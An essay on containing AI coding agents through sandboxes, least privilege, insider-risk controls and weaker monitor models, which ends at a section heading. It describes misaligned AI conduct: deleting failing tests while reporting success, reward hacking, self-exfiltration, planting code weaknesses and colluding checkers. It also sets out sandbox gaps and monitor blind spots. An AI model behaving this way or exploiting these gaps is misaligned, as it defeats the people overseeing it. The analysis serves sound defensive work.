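# Containing an AI coder that cannot be guaranteed safe

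## What an AI coder does and why its safety cannot be guaranteed

An AI coder is an AI model that writes software and can run commands, edit files and test its own work. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub's Copilot agent are examples. A person describes a job in ordinary language, the AI coder does it, and the person often looks only at the finished result. To do the job, the AI coder needs some of the access a human programmer would have.

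Nobody can prove that a capable model will never act against the people using it. Developers try to make this unlikely through alignment, which means making a model want, or reliably do, what they intend. Containment, often called AI control, consists of limits and checks outside the model, meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it knowingly acts against its developers' intent.

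### How an AI coder works

The model in an AI coder only produces text. A surrounding program, the scaffold, turns some of that text into action. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit METR, the scaffold gives the model tools and manages the interaction loop.

The scaffold starts the loop by sending the model a description of the task and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result, including any error messages, to the model's input. The model then outputs its next request, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is done or reaches a limit on time or text.

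Suppose a hospital wants a date filter in its billing program so that a clerk can view only March's invoices. The AI coder searches the project for the screen that lists invoices and the database query behind it. It adds two date boxes to the screen and a condition to the query, then runs the program's tests. One test fails, perhaps because the database stores a time with each date and the new condition leaves out every invoice issued during 31 March. The AI coder reads the error, corrects the condition and runs the tests again.

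For this job it must be able to:

- read the source code of the invoice screen and the query, the description of the database's columns, and the existing tests;
- change the screen, the query and the tests, since a new feature needs new tests;
- run the tests and a trial copy of the billing program, filled with made-up invoices.

An AI coder does not need real patient records, the password to the live database or an open internet connection, but it can easily end up with all of them if it runs under the account of a programmer who has them.

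### What AI coders can do in late 2026

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of mostly software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to a model. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. By May 2026, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR's tasks did not give reliable readings above 16 hours, so its November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving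 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

This number measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. On tasks they complete, AI coders are typically several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also not spread evenly across tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

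The exact time horizons are also uncertain, and the trend is safer to rely on. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error. A measured horizon of 10 hours might then be about 4 hours, or 23.

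Most of METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, because they come with a full description and an automatic score. The models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But the best recent models reached "borderline above the bar" on that work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

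Companies have adopted AI coders without waiting for their judgment to improve. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase (that is, made part of the shared program), up from low single digits in February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article also reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

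The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to its share of the work, though. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said in October 2025 that an earlier figure of 90% depended heavily on what one counts, and that the productivity gain was probably much smaller than the percentage suggested. This is consistent with Anthropic's own account in August 2026 that AI help had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to a news report carried by Webull. By November, a METR study had raised the possibility of a twofold speedup, Newsroom America reports.

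Outside the AI companies, Amplifying's market tracker *Agent Trends* found AI agents' marks on 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled on GitHub up to late September 2026. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change. The count misses AI-written code that a person submits without a mark, and it excludes private projects such as a hospital's.

### Why nobody can guarantee good behaviour

A programmer who writes a billing program by hand states what it should do, line by line, and a colleague can trace any result back to the lines that produced it. To make a language model, developers instead set up a network of billions of numbers, score its outputs, and adjust the numbers so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and nobody can yet work them out from the numbers well enough to say what the model will do in every case.

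So a model learns what the scoring can detect. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error form of this training, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It works well for a task like "Add a filter that passes these tests" but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined, as in "Do what the hospital would want, and stop if something looks wrong." A model can also get the score without really doing the task, which is called a reward hack. After an evaluation, METR's staff search the runs for reward hacks and correct the results.

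Testing the finished model helps, but tests sample only some of the situations it will meet. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one out of every thousand sessions, at random. A developer who runs a thousand test sessions, about as many as METR runs for one model, has a 37% chance of seeing no harm (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Across a million real sessions, the same model would cause harm about a thousand times. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test sessions resemble the real ones. GPT-5 consistently succeeded at one task and consistently failed at another of similar length, which suggests that behaviour can depend on details a tester may never think to vary. Test results would be even less informative if the model could tell a test from real use.

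The remaining hope is that alignment training carries over to situations it never covered. Anthropic's 2026 risk assessments contain support for this hope and some reasons to doubt it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* examined Claude Opus 4.6, which the company's own staff used heavily for coding, and concluded that the model had no dangerous goals that it would pursue consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. Part of the case was the model's continuity with earlier Claude models, which Anthropic already had experience with. If good behaviour broke down whenever a model left its training situations, wide use should have produced plenty of signs. The August 2026 *Risk Report* again argued from experience with earlier models, and rated severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic as "very unlikely" in its newer ones.

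The same documents also cover context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic's term for bad behaviour that appears in some situations and not in others, which is what a failure to carry over would look like. The February assessment found a limited amount of it. In August the company argued that the expected harm from undiscovered severe cases was low, but conceded that some forms might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected, and that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic had already admitted in April 2026 to errors that reflected a standard of rigor "insufficient for more capable future models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

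All of this is a developer's judgment of its own product, and the argument from earlier models gets weaker with every jump in ability. On this evidence, alignment training seems to carry over well enough for most ordinary work, but it does not carry over dependably enough for anyone to vouch for a model in a situation nobody has tried.

### Mistakes, misuse and misalignment

An AI coder can do damage for quite different reasons. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, sort the causes by who, if anyone, means harm. In a mistake, the model does not know that its output will lead to harm. In misuse, a person instructs the model to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the model knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. (They add a fourth group, structural risks,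 for harm that arises between many people and systems with no single one at fault.)

All of these could happen at the hospital. If the filter silently drops invoices from the last day of the month and the AI coder does not know, that is a mistake. If a dishonest clerk asks for a filter that hides certain invoices from the auditors, that is misuse. If the AI coder cannot get the filter to work, deletes the failing test and reports success despite every indication that the filter is broken, that is misalignment, even without a grand plan. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" very broadly, to include learned biases and harm that a model makes no attempt to hide. They also warn that the groups overlap.

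They leave mistakes out of their strategy because they argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already keeps severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare and should work about as well on AI mistakes. Anthropic, by contrast, includes inadvertent tampering in its definition of sabotage and lists "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of catastrophe.

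Whether a fault is accidental or deliberate matters less for designing a check than for deciding how far to trust one that has worked so far. The same check can stop both kinds of fault, but a misaligned model might place its faults where the tests would miss them. A test that catches nine in ten mistakes may therefore catch far fewer deliberate faults.

### Alignment, containment and trust

Shah and colleagues divide the defences against misalignment into two lines. The first is alignment, which uses better oversight during training to produce a model that does not pursue misaligned goals. The second is containment, which uses measures such as access control and monitoring (automatic or human inspection of a model's actions, outputs or written reasoning). They borrow containment from computer security and treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider". Alignment has to produce a model with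 the right goals, whereas containment only has to show that a misaligned model could not do serious harm with the access it has. People can inspect a network setting or a list of permissions in a way that they cannot inspect the billions of numbers that make up a model.

Some containment measures use one model to check another, and they distinguish trusted models from untrusted ones. A trusted model is one that people judge safe to use as a checker, usually because it is too weak to do serious harm on its own. An untrusted model is capable enough to do serious harm, and nobody has established that it behaves well.

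The weakness that makes a checker safe also limits what it can understand. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between overseer and system widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI for oversight because human overseers alone will not be enough.

### Two routes to harm

An AI coder can do harm while it works, through the commands it runs and the files and network addresses it reaches. At the hospital, it might delete the invoice archive or copy patient records to an outside server. This danger lasts as long as the session, and its size depends on the access the hospital has granted.

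The code that the AI coder writes poses a separate danger when the hospital adopts it. A flaw in the date filter does no harm in a trial copy full of invented invoices. Once the hospital merges the change, the filter runs inside the real billing program, with access to every patient's account, and it may run for years after the session ends. Even a perfect restriction on the AI coder's own access would not prevent this. Reviewing the finished code, even perfectly, is not enough either, because the AI coder could already have deleted an archive while working.

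Anthropic's list of ways in which a model might cause a catastrophe from inside an organisation includes both harm through the model's actions, such as copying itself to outside computers, and harm through what it leaves behind, such as a hidden weakness planted in code to help a later misaligned model. The company considers serious harm very unlikely where models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people stay heavily involved in reviewing it. It considers such harm "highly plausible" where models routinely handle significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do, though the likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on the monitoring. The figures on merged code suggest that people are not reviewing it heavily, because if engineers ship eight times as much code as before, either people read each line less carefully or machines do more of the reading.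 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names the oversight of AI agents' actions as one of three things that the public should be able to track.

People who accept all this still disagree about which safeguards to prioritise. Some hold that restricting where the code runs provides most of the protection, since an AI coder that can reach only the billing project and a trial database can do little damage whatever its goals. Others would treat the AI coder as a possibly disloyal employee and rely on limited access, monitoring and a second reviewer. Organisations already use these measures against insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it, deliberately or by mistake. Advocates of verification would judge the code, whoever wrote it, and adopt it only if it passes review, tests or a proof that it meets its specification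 (a precise statement of what the program must do). Sceptics expect containment to fail against a system more capable than the people and programs guarding it, an argument that goes back to an older debate about keeping an AI in a box.

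## The view that restricting where the code runs does most of the work

Security engineers have dealt with untrustworthy programs for more than fifty years, and supporters of this view see an AI coder as another one. They would run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can reach only approved files and network addresses. They argue that even if the AI coder behaves badly, it can do little damage there.

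If a programmer tells an AI coder to leave the invoice archive alone, the archive is safe only as long as the model complies. A sandbox relies instead on the operating system, the software that controls a computer's files and connections. An ordinary program must go through the operating system to open a file or contact another computer, and the operating system can block the attempt. The block works the same way whether the model made a mistake, followed a dishonest clerk's orders or had goals of its own. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic writes that the boundary holds "regardless of what the model chose to run".

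After an AI model under test broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, wrote in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the involvement of AI did not change the fix. It recommended isolating whatever runs code, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, watching the accounts that machines use, and giving each program or person only the access the task needs (least privilege).

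### Where the idea comes from

Butler Lampson, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), described a customer who runs someone else's program. Engineers already knew how to stop such a program from opening files without permission, but it might still not work as advertised, or it might pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

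Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. Others are much less obvious; for example, the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode a little of the customer's data in the amount.

Lampson rejected the simplest remedy, "total isolation", as impractical. It would forbid the confined program from calling any other program, but a program needs the operating system for almost everything it does. He proposed instead that any program it calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts that program. The customer has to trust the operating system because nobody can confine it, so its designers have to find and block the leaks one by one. Lampson thought this was feasible, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every leak in a system of even moderate complexity.

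He also pointed out that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes when a program runs, not a property of the program. This makes the idea attractive for AI, because a hospital can confine an AI coder without knowing anything about its goals, although it then has to trust whatever does the confining.

Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, set out eight design principles. Under least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In the paper's airline example, a reservations agent can make and cancel bookings, but only a boarding agent can also print the passenger list. The rule limits the damage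 from an accident and makes investigations easier, since only the programs that hold a privilege could have misused it.

Another of the eight is denial by default, which they called "fail-safe defaults". A system should forbid anything not expressly permitted. They reasoned that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves an address off a list of permitted ones, a legitimate program stops working and somebody complains, but an address missing from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed for years.

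Saltzer and Schroeder were cautious about what such principles could achieve. Proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. They reported that in penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems, users had always been able to write programs that obtained information without authorisation.

### What happens to a command in Claude Code's sandbox

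Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code applies most of these principles. If the AI coder requests a command that runs the billing program's tests, Claude Code starts the command inside a boundary that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux.

The first limits are on files. The command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added. Some files inside the project stay locked, including Claude Code's own settings, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access. But the command can read nearly everything on the computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them.

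The command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that passes traffic along, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each destination against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. When a command tries to reach a domain that is not on the list, Claude Code normally holds the connection and prompts the user. A stricter setting makes the proxy refuse the connection without a prompt. Software that cannot work through a proxy, including most database drivers, cannot reach the network at all.

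Tests usually start other programs, such as a small web server or a script that fills a table with invoices. These programs, and any they start in turn, inherit the same limits. This is Lampson's rule about called programs, and it matters more for an AI coder than for most software because an AI coder's job is to write new programs. Without inheritance, it could write a short script to do whatever its own commands are blocked from doing.

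Credentials, the passwords and keys that prove who someone is, need separate treatment. A user can hide a credential from sandboxed commands entirely or mask it. Masking lets a command use a credential without having access to its real value. The command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value as the request leaves for an approved destination.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar arrangement for the cloud version of Claude Code. The programmer's login for GitHub, the site that hosts the project, never enters the sandbox. When the AI coder sends changes to GitHub, a proxy attaches the login only after checking that the changes are going to the agreed branch (a separate line of work within the project).

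The sandbox on a user's own machine has large, documented gaps. It is off by default and covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it, under permission rules that Claude Code itself applies. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after the user or a second model approves. A stricter setting prevents these retries.

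Anthropic's documentation describes sandboxing as a way to reduce risk, not a complete isolation boundary. The company's launch announcement promised that even a successful prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions someone has hidden in a web page or file, would be "fully isolated". The documentation is more accurate, because with the default settings a command can read a key file and send data to any domain the user has approved.

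### Why files and network both need limits

Anthropic insists on limiting both file and network access because neither limit is enough alone. With only file limits, the AI coder could read the programmer's keys and send them to an outside server. With only network limits, it could alter a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, and reach the network through that program.

The protection also depends on which sites are approved. The proxy checks where traffic is going but, by default, does not inspect encrypted contents. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data leak out, because anyone can have an account there. A hospital that approves one large file-sharing site therefore loses much of the network limit's protection, even though every other site remains blocked.

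### OpenAI's defaults for Codex

OpenAI builds its sandbox from similar parts but starts from stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's own machine runs with the sandbox on, the network off and writing limited to the project folder and temporary folders. It needs approval to exceed these limits. It also treats the project's version history as read-only, which makes it harder for a bad session to destroy the earlier versions a programmer would need to undo the damage.

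The cloud version of Codex applies least privilege by reducing access after setup. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has supplied, for instance to download a project's dependencies. OpenAI removes the secrets before the model starts work and keeps the network off from then on unless the user turns it on.

OpenAI ships Codex with network access off, but its own engineers use it with limited access. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a managed network policy that lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Engineers cannot override settings that administrators have made compulsory. OpenAI's decision to allow this access internally is some evidence that a fully closed sandbox is too restrictive for everyday engineering.

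### Approval fatigue

Without the sandbox, Claude Code protects the user mainly by asking permission before it changes a file or runs most commands. By default it can only read. These requests may give the user less control than they appear to, because a busy programmer may get one every minute or two and soon stop reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Saltzer and Schroeder had already listed ease of use among their principles, so that people would routinely apply protections correctly.

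With a sandbox, a programmer sets one boundary instead of approving many commands one by one. Commands can run inside the boundary without a prompt because the operating system limits what they can touch. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Most of the remaining prompts should be requests to leave the boundary, which are the ones worth reading.

The figure counts interruptions, not accidents. It shows that the sandbox makes Claude Code more convenient. People may also read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic did not report whether they do. The sandbox can also become less restrictive over time. If the user answers a network request with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code allows that destination in future sessions too, and after a few months the list of allowed destinations may be long.

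Both companies now let users hand some of these decisions to a second model. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, examines only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and the action does not run if the review fails or times out. This should reduce fatigue further, but it gives up part of the original argument for sandboxing, because approval to leave the sandbox now depends on a model's judgment.

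### What the AI coder still shares with the computer

Lampson's customer had to trust the operating system because the confined program shared it with everyone else. Saltzer and Schroeder generalized this point in their principle of "least common mechanism", that designers should keep shared parts to a minimum because each one is a possible path between users. The main kinds of isolation differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on.

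| Kind of isolation | What it still shares with the host | What it encloses when running Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel (the core of the operating system) and, by default, read access to most files | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| Container | The kernel, plus any folders the user connects | All of Claude Code, including its file and web tools |
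| Virtual machine | The physical hardware and the software that divides it up, plus any folders the user connects | All of Claude Code and a complete operating system of its own |

A container gives a program its own view of files and running processes, but a serious flaw in the kernel it shares with the host could still let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program would have to take over or bypass that kernel and then get through the layer beneath it. Anthropic describes virtual machines as the strongest separation available and uses them for its cloud sessions. It considers Claude Code's built-in sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work, because too much of Claude Code runs outside it.

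Stronger separation takes more effort to set up, and it doesn't limit access that the user grants on purpose. An AI coder in a virtual machine with an open network connection can still leak anything it can read. Under any of these arrangements, every file the AI coder reads also goes to the model's provider as input, unless the organisation runs the model itself. If a hospital left patient records in the project folder and the AI coder read them, the provider would receive them even if the sandbox worked as intended.

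### The billing job inside the limits

The date filter suits this approach because the job requires little access. The hospital could set up a virtual machine containing the billing project, the software needed to run it and a test database of invented invoices. The AI coder could write to the project folder but to nothing else important. It would have no password for the live database, and it could connect only to the model's provider and to the proxy that accepts finished changes on one branch.

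Putting the database inside the virtual machine avoids a connection problem. In Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the tests could probably not connect to a trial database running elsewhere on the programmer's machine, because most database drivers do not work through the sandbox's proxy. The documented workaround is to run the test command outside the sandbox, where it has all of the programmer's access. Anthropic tells users to review a script each time it is run this way, since Claude can edit any script in the project folder.

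The virtual machine contains no invoice archive for the AI coder to delete, and the patient records in it are invented. The AI coder could still wreck the project folder, but the hospital has another copy and would lose an afternoon's work at most. Unless the virtual machine has a flaw, the worst the AI coder could do is write a bad filter.

### The argument that ordinary safeguards are enough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this thinking from single programs to AI as a whole. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think society can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and they focus mainly on how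 to do that. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

Proponents of this view see little future in either extreme of control. At one extreme, alignment leaves safety decisions to the model, which often lacks the context to make them. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, and giving the model enough private information to find out would violate least privilege. At the other extreme, a person approves every action. This removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

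They find many tested methods in computer security and safety engineering. Least privilege and access controls come from computer security. Safety engineering contributes fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set threshold. They also recommend audits, monitoring, formal verification and making actions reversible. A sandbox is one of many safeguards on their list, and they do not expect any single one to be enough.

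They argue that the primary defences against misalignment lie "downstream" of the model, in the systems and institutions around it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They expect organisations to grant access gradually, so that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. A model that took its orders far too literally would fail long before then. They regard a model that only pretends to behave well as a serious engineering problem, and they think AI can help detect it.

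The argument depends on the premise that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. If METR's horizon has kept doubling every four months, AI coders can now handle tasks about thirty times as long as they could when the essay appeared in April 2025. That alone does not refute the premise, because the people guarding an AI coder have better AI too. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect such domains to be rare. If programming became one, adding a person to the team would no longer provide much of a check.

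The essay relies on organisations being slow to hand over important work, an assumption that looks weaker for software than for most fields. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's merged code in little more than a year. Anthropic is not a typical employer, and its engineers had some experience with earlier models, but it is still an important organisation that handed over such work quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their economic argument but finds AI's risks abnormal. The reply mostly concerns misuse. They argue that restricting access to models gains a few months at best, and that governments should use that time to strengthen the systems an attacker would target. They also grant that the transition will not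 be smooth by default, and name hospitals among the places that are under-defended. In the billing example, a hospital with two overworked programmers may not have installed this tradition's safeguards, even though they are well understood.

### What a sandbox leaves undecided

Confinement addresses only one of Lampson's two dangers, the leak. He saw no general technical remedy for the other, a program that does not work as advertised, short of certifying the program. He did think the customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence. With the date filter, that evidence would be an invoice missing from a list, and somebody would have to notice the gap.

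A sandbox cannot distinguish a good filter from a bad one. It has to let the AI coder change the project, or the AI coder is useless. It also has to let the finished change out, and the sandbox's limits no longer apply after that. OpenAI advises users to review Codex's changes like any other proposed code, but that review is a separate safeguard with its own problems.

Confinement also makes an AI coder less useful. Lampson accepted that some programs that otherwise work would fail when confined, and Anthropic's documentation gives current examples. Docker, the most widely used tool for running containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, nor does a file-watching program that a popular testing tool relies on. With the network off, an AI coder also cannot download a missing library or look up why a new version has stopped working. Each exception to the restrictions makes the coder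 more useful but also weakens the boundary.

The hospital needs hardly any exceptions for the date filter. But suppose it next asks the AI coder to find out why last night's invoices didn't go out and to fix the problem by morning. The AI coder now needs the live system's logs, probably the live database, and permission to restart the program that sends the invoices. Least privilege allows all of this because the job requires it. The hospital can still block everything else, but this access is enough to delete real invoices or send patients the wrong ones.

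## The view that an AI coder should be treated as a possibly disloyal employee

The overnight invoice repair would be a routine job for a human systems administrator, who would need the same access. Hospitals give administrators this access every day without proof that they will never misuse it. Supporters of the insider-risk view want to manage an AI coder the same way. They accept that a useful one needs real access, and they would arrange its work so that it can't do much damage before somebody notices.

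*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies one definition of an insider to both people and AI, changing only the word "person" to "entity". Martin once headed the British government's protective-security agency, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

"Disloyal" overstates what the view assumes, because insider risk includes accidents. An administrator might delete a hospital's database out of spite or because he typed the wrong name, and denying his account permission to delete it prevents both.

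For the invoice repair, the hospital would give the AI coder its own account. If it used a programmer's account, the logs would attribute its actions to that programmer. The new account would let it read the logs and the invoice tables and restart the sending program, but not delete records. Its permissions would expire in the morning. Every command would go into a log that the account could not edit. A second reviewer would have to approve any change to the live database, and somebody on duty could suspend the account during the job.

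A supporter of sandboxing would agree with most of this. But people who hold the insider-risk view also expect trouble inside the limits, because the job itself requires dangerous permissions, so they rely much more on monitoring and review. They also don't think skill should automatically bring authority. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, gives the example of a brilliant analyst who still doesn't get signing rights on the company's treasury account.

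An AI coder's internet access should be easier to restrict than a person's. Shah and colleagues suggest that a company could give an AI coder read-only access to the internet, plus a short list of sites it may send data to. Human engineers could not work like that because they do too many different things in a week, but an AI coder that runs only for a single overnight repair has no reason to send data anywhere unrelated to that repair.

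### Three versions of the proposal

Google DeepMind's strategy paper of April 2025 makes containment the second line of defence, behind alignment. At present a developer can often argue that a model is too weak to cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues think this argument may soon stop working. A developer could instead argue that if the model did something harmful, people would notice and step in before the harm became severe. To support that argument, Shah and colleagues ask developers to give the model its own identity and permissions, log and audit what it does, look for unusual behaviour and monitor it with other AI systems. They call their thinking on security particularly tentative.

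By June 2026 Google had turned this into a plan for the AI agents it uses internally. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) compare the arrangement to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can still brake. Google grants permissions step by step as an agent's behaviour earns them. The safeguards get stricter as models get better at evading detection and more capable of harm. Low-risk actions that can be undone need only a review afterwards, but a supervisor has to block the most dangerous actions before they happen.

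Google has also built a prototype monitor and run it on a million coding tasks. Most of what it flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Fortune that the company was "pretty far underway" with the plan (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself*).

Google builds and sells AI agents, so it stands to gain from a plan that lets it use models whose alignment it cannot guarantee. Shah and Flynn write that they want to "confidently deploy capable AI today". But Google's own systems would be the first harmed if the plan failed.

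The second version is addressed to the US government. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues wrote *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. They point out that AI models now run on classified military networks, and that the Pentagon's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. But most of the government's insider-risk rules apply to "a person" or "personnel", so nobody may be responsible for applying them to a model.

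One of the memo's human examples is close to an AI coder's position. Terry Childs was the principal network engineer for San Francisco's city government, with legitimate administrative access to its fibre-optic network, and he denied the city control over parts of it. To guard against an AI equivalent, Pistillo and colleagues ask the government to:

- test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work;
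- monitor it continuously and promptly block harmful actions;
- add controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and the monitoring.

They also want a list of behaviours that would disqualify a model from access, much as a person can lose a security clearance.

Their argument that the rules have a gap is stronger than their claim that the insider risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. Anyone can check for the gap by reading the rules. But their evidence that models misbehave comes mostly from experiments, and they concede that models may not act the same way in real use.

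Apollo also sells the kind of continuous monitoring that the memo recommends. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission alongside profit. It had taken money from investors and was building safety products, starting with tools to observe and control AI coders. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* advertises Watcher, which checks an AI coder's actions before they run. The company has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of its funders and may put the mission first. Mark Beall, the memo's co-author from the AI Policy Network, runs that group's dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to his biography at FAS, and was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's AI centre.

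Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) for companies that use models they did not train. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and asks companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A hospital, for example, might rent its model from any supplier, but it would decide for itself what the model may access and would remain responsible whatever the supplier promised.

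He lists seven principles. No single model should be indispensable to an important outcome or verify its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a readable, tamper-proof record. Companies should keep testing the whole system, including how it fails. They should control access independently of the model. Audits should also be independent of the model. Companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and be able to stop it mid-task. When something goes wrong, they should promptly tell the people affected.

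Nadella does not mention that Microsoft would benefit if companies followed his advice. Microsoft sells identity, security and cloud software to large organisations, and offers them models from several developers. It would have a larger market for these products if every company kept its controls outside the model and avoided depending on one supplier. This is a reason to examine the argument more closely, though much of it is standard security advice that long predates Microsoft's AI business.

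### Why a weaker model might check a stronger one

At most companies a second programmer reviews important changes. This practice is difficult to sustain with AI coders because they produce so much. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck once an organisation goes from one experimental agent to hundreds. Apollo's business depends on this being true, but a rough calculation supports it. Suppose a company's AI coders take 100,000 actions a day and people review one in a hundred, at five minutes each. The reviews would take about 83 hours a day, which would require more than ten full-time reviewers.

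In most proposals, a weaker model that people have more reason to trust generally checks the work of the strong, untrusted AI coder and sends doubtful cases to a person. If the work is scarce or important enough, a person can check all of it. Shah and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which a monitor that is cheap to run checks everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to more capable and expensive ones.

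Weakness is a reason to trust a checker, because testers can gather decent evidence about what a model is able to do, whereas nobody knows how to prove that it has good intentions. To help a misaligned AI coder on purpose, a checker would have to recognise the situation, work out what the other model was doing and approve the work without being caught. A checker that fails much simpler tests of strategic reasoning probably can't do this, whatever its goals. It also has less opportunity than the coder to do harm, since it only produces a verdict.

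The checker's weakness also limits what it can catch. A weak model can detect that an AI coder told to repair the invoice program has started copying patient records. It may miss a subtle change to how the program rounds amounts that will overcharge some patients next month. As AI coders improve, more of their work will be too subtle for a weak model to check. A company could use a stronger checker, but it would then have less reason to believe that the checker is harmless.

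Sending doubtful cases to people helps only if the checker can identify them. According to Shah and colleagues, language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty. If a checker misinterprets code and approves it with high confidence, the code never reaches a person.

Another option is to use the previous generation of models as checkers, on the grounds that people have already aligned them and have experience with them. Shah and colleagues think this works to the extent that alignment works. It is therefore a poor basis for a second line of defence, which is supposed to hold when alignment has failed. Experiments on such arrangements have found that they can reduce the harm a misaligned model does but not rule it out, and that they sacrifice some usefulness or require some human effort.

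### Nested black boxes

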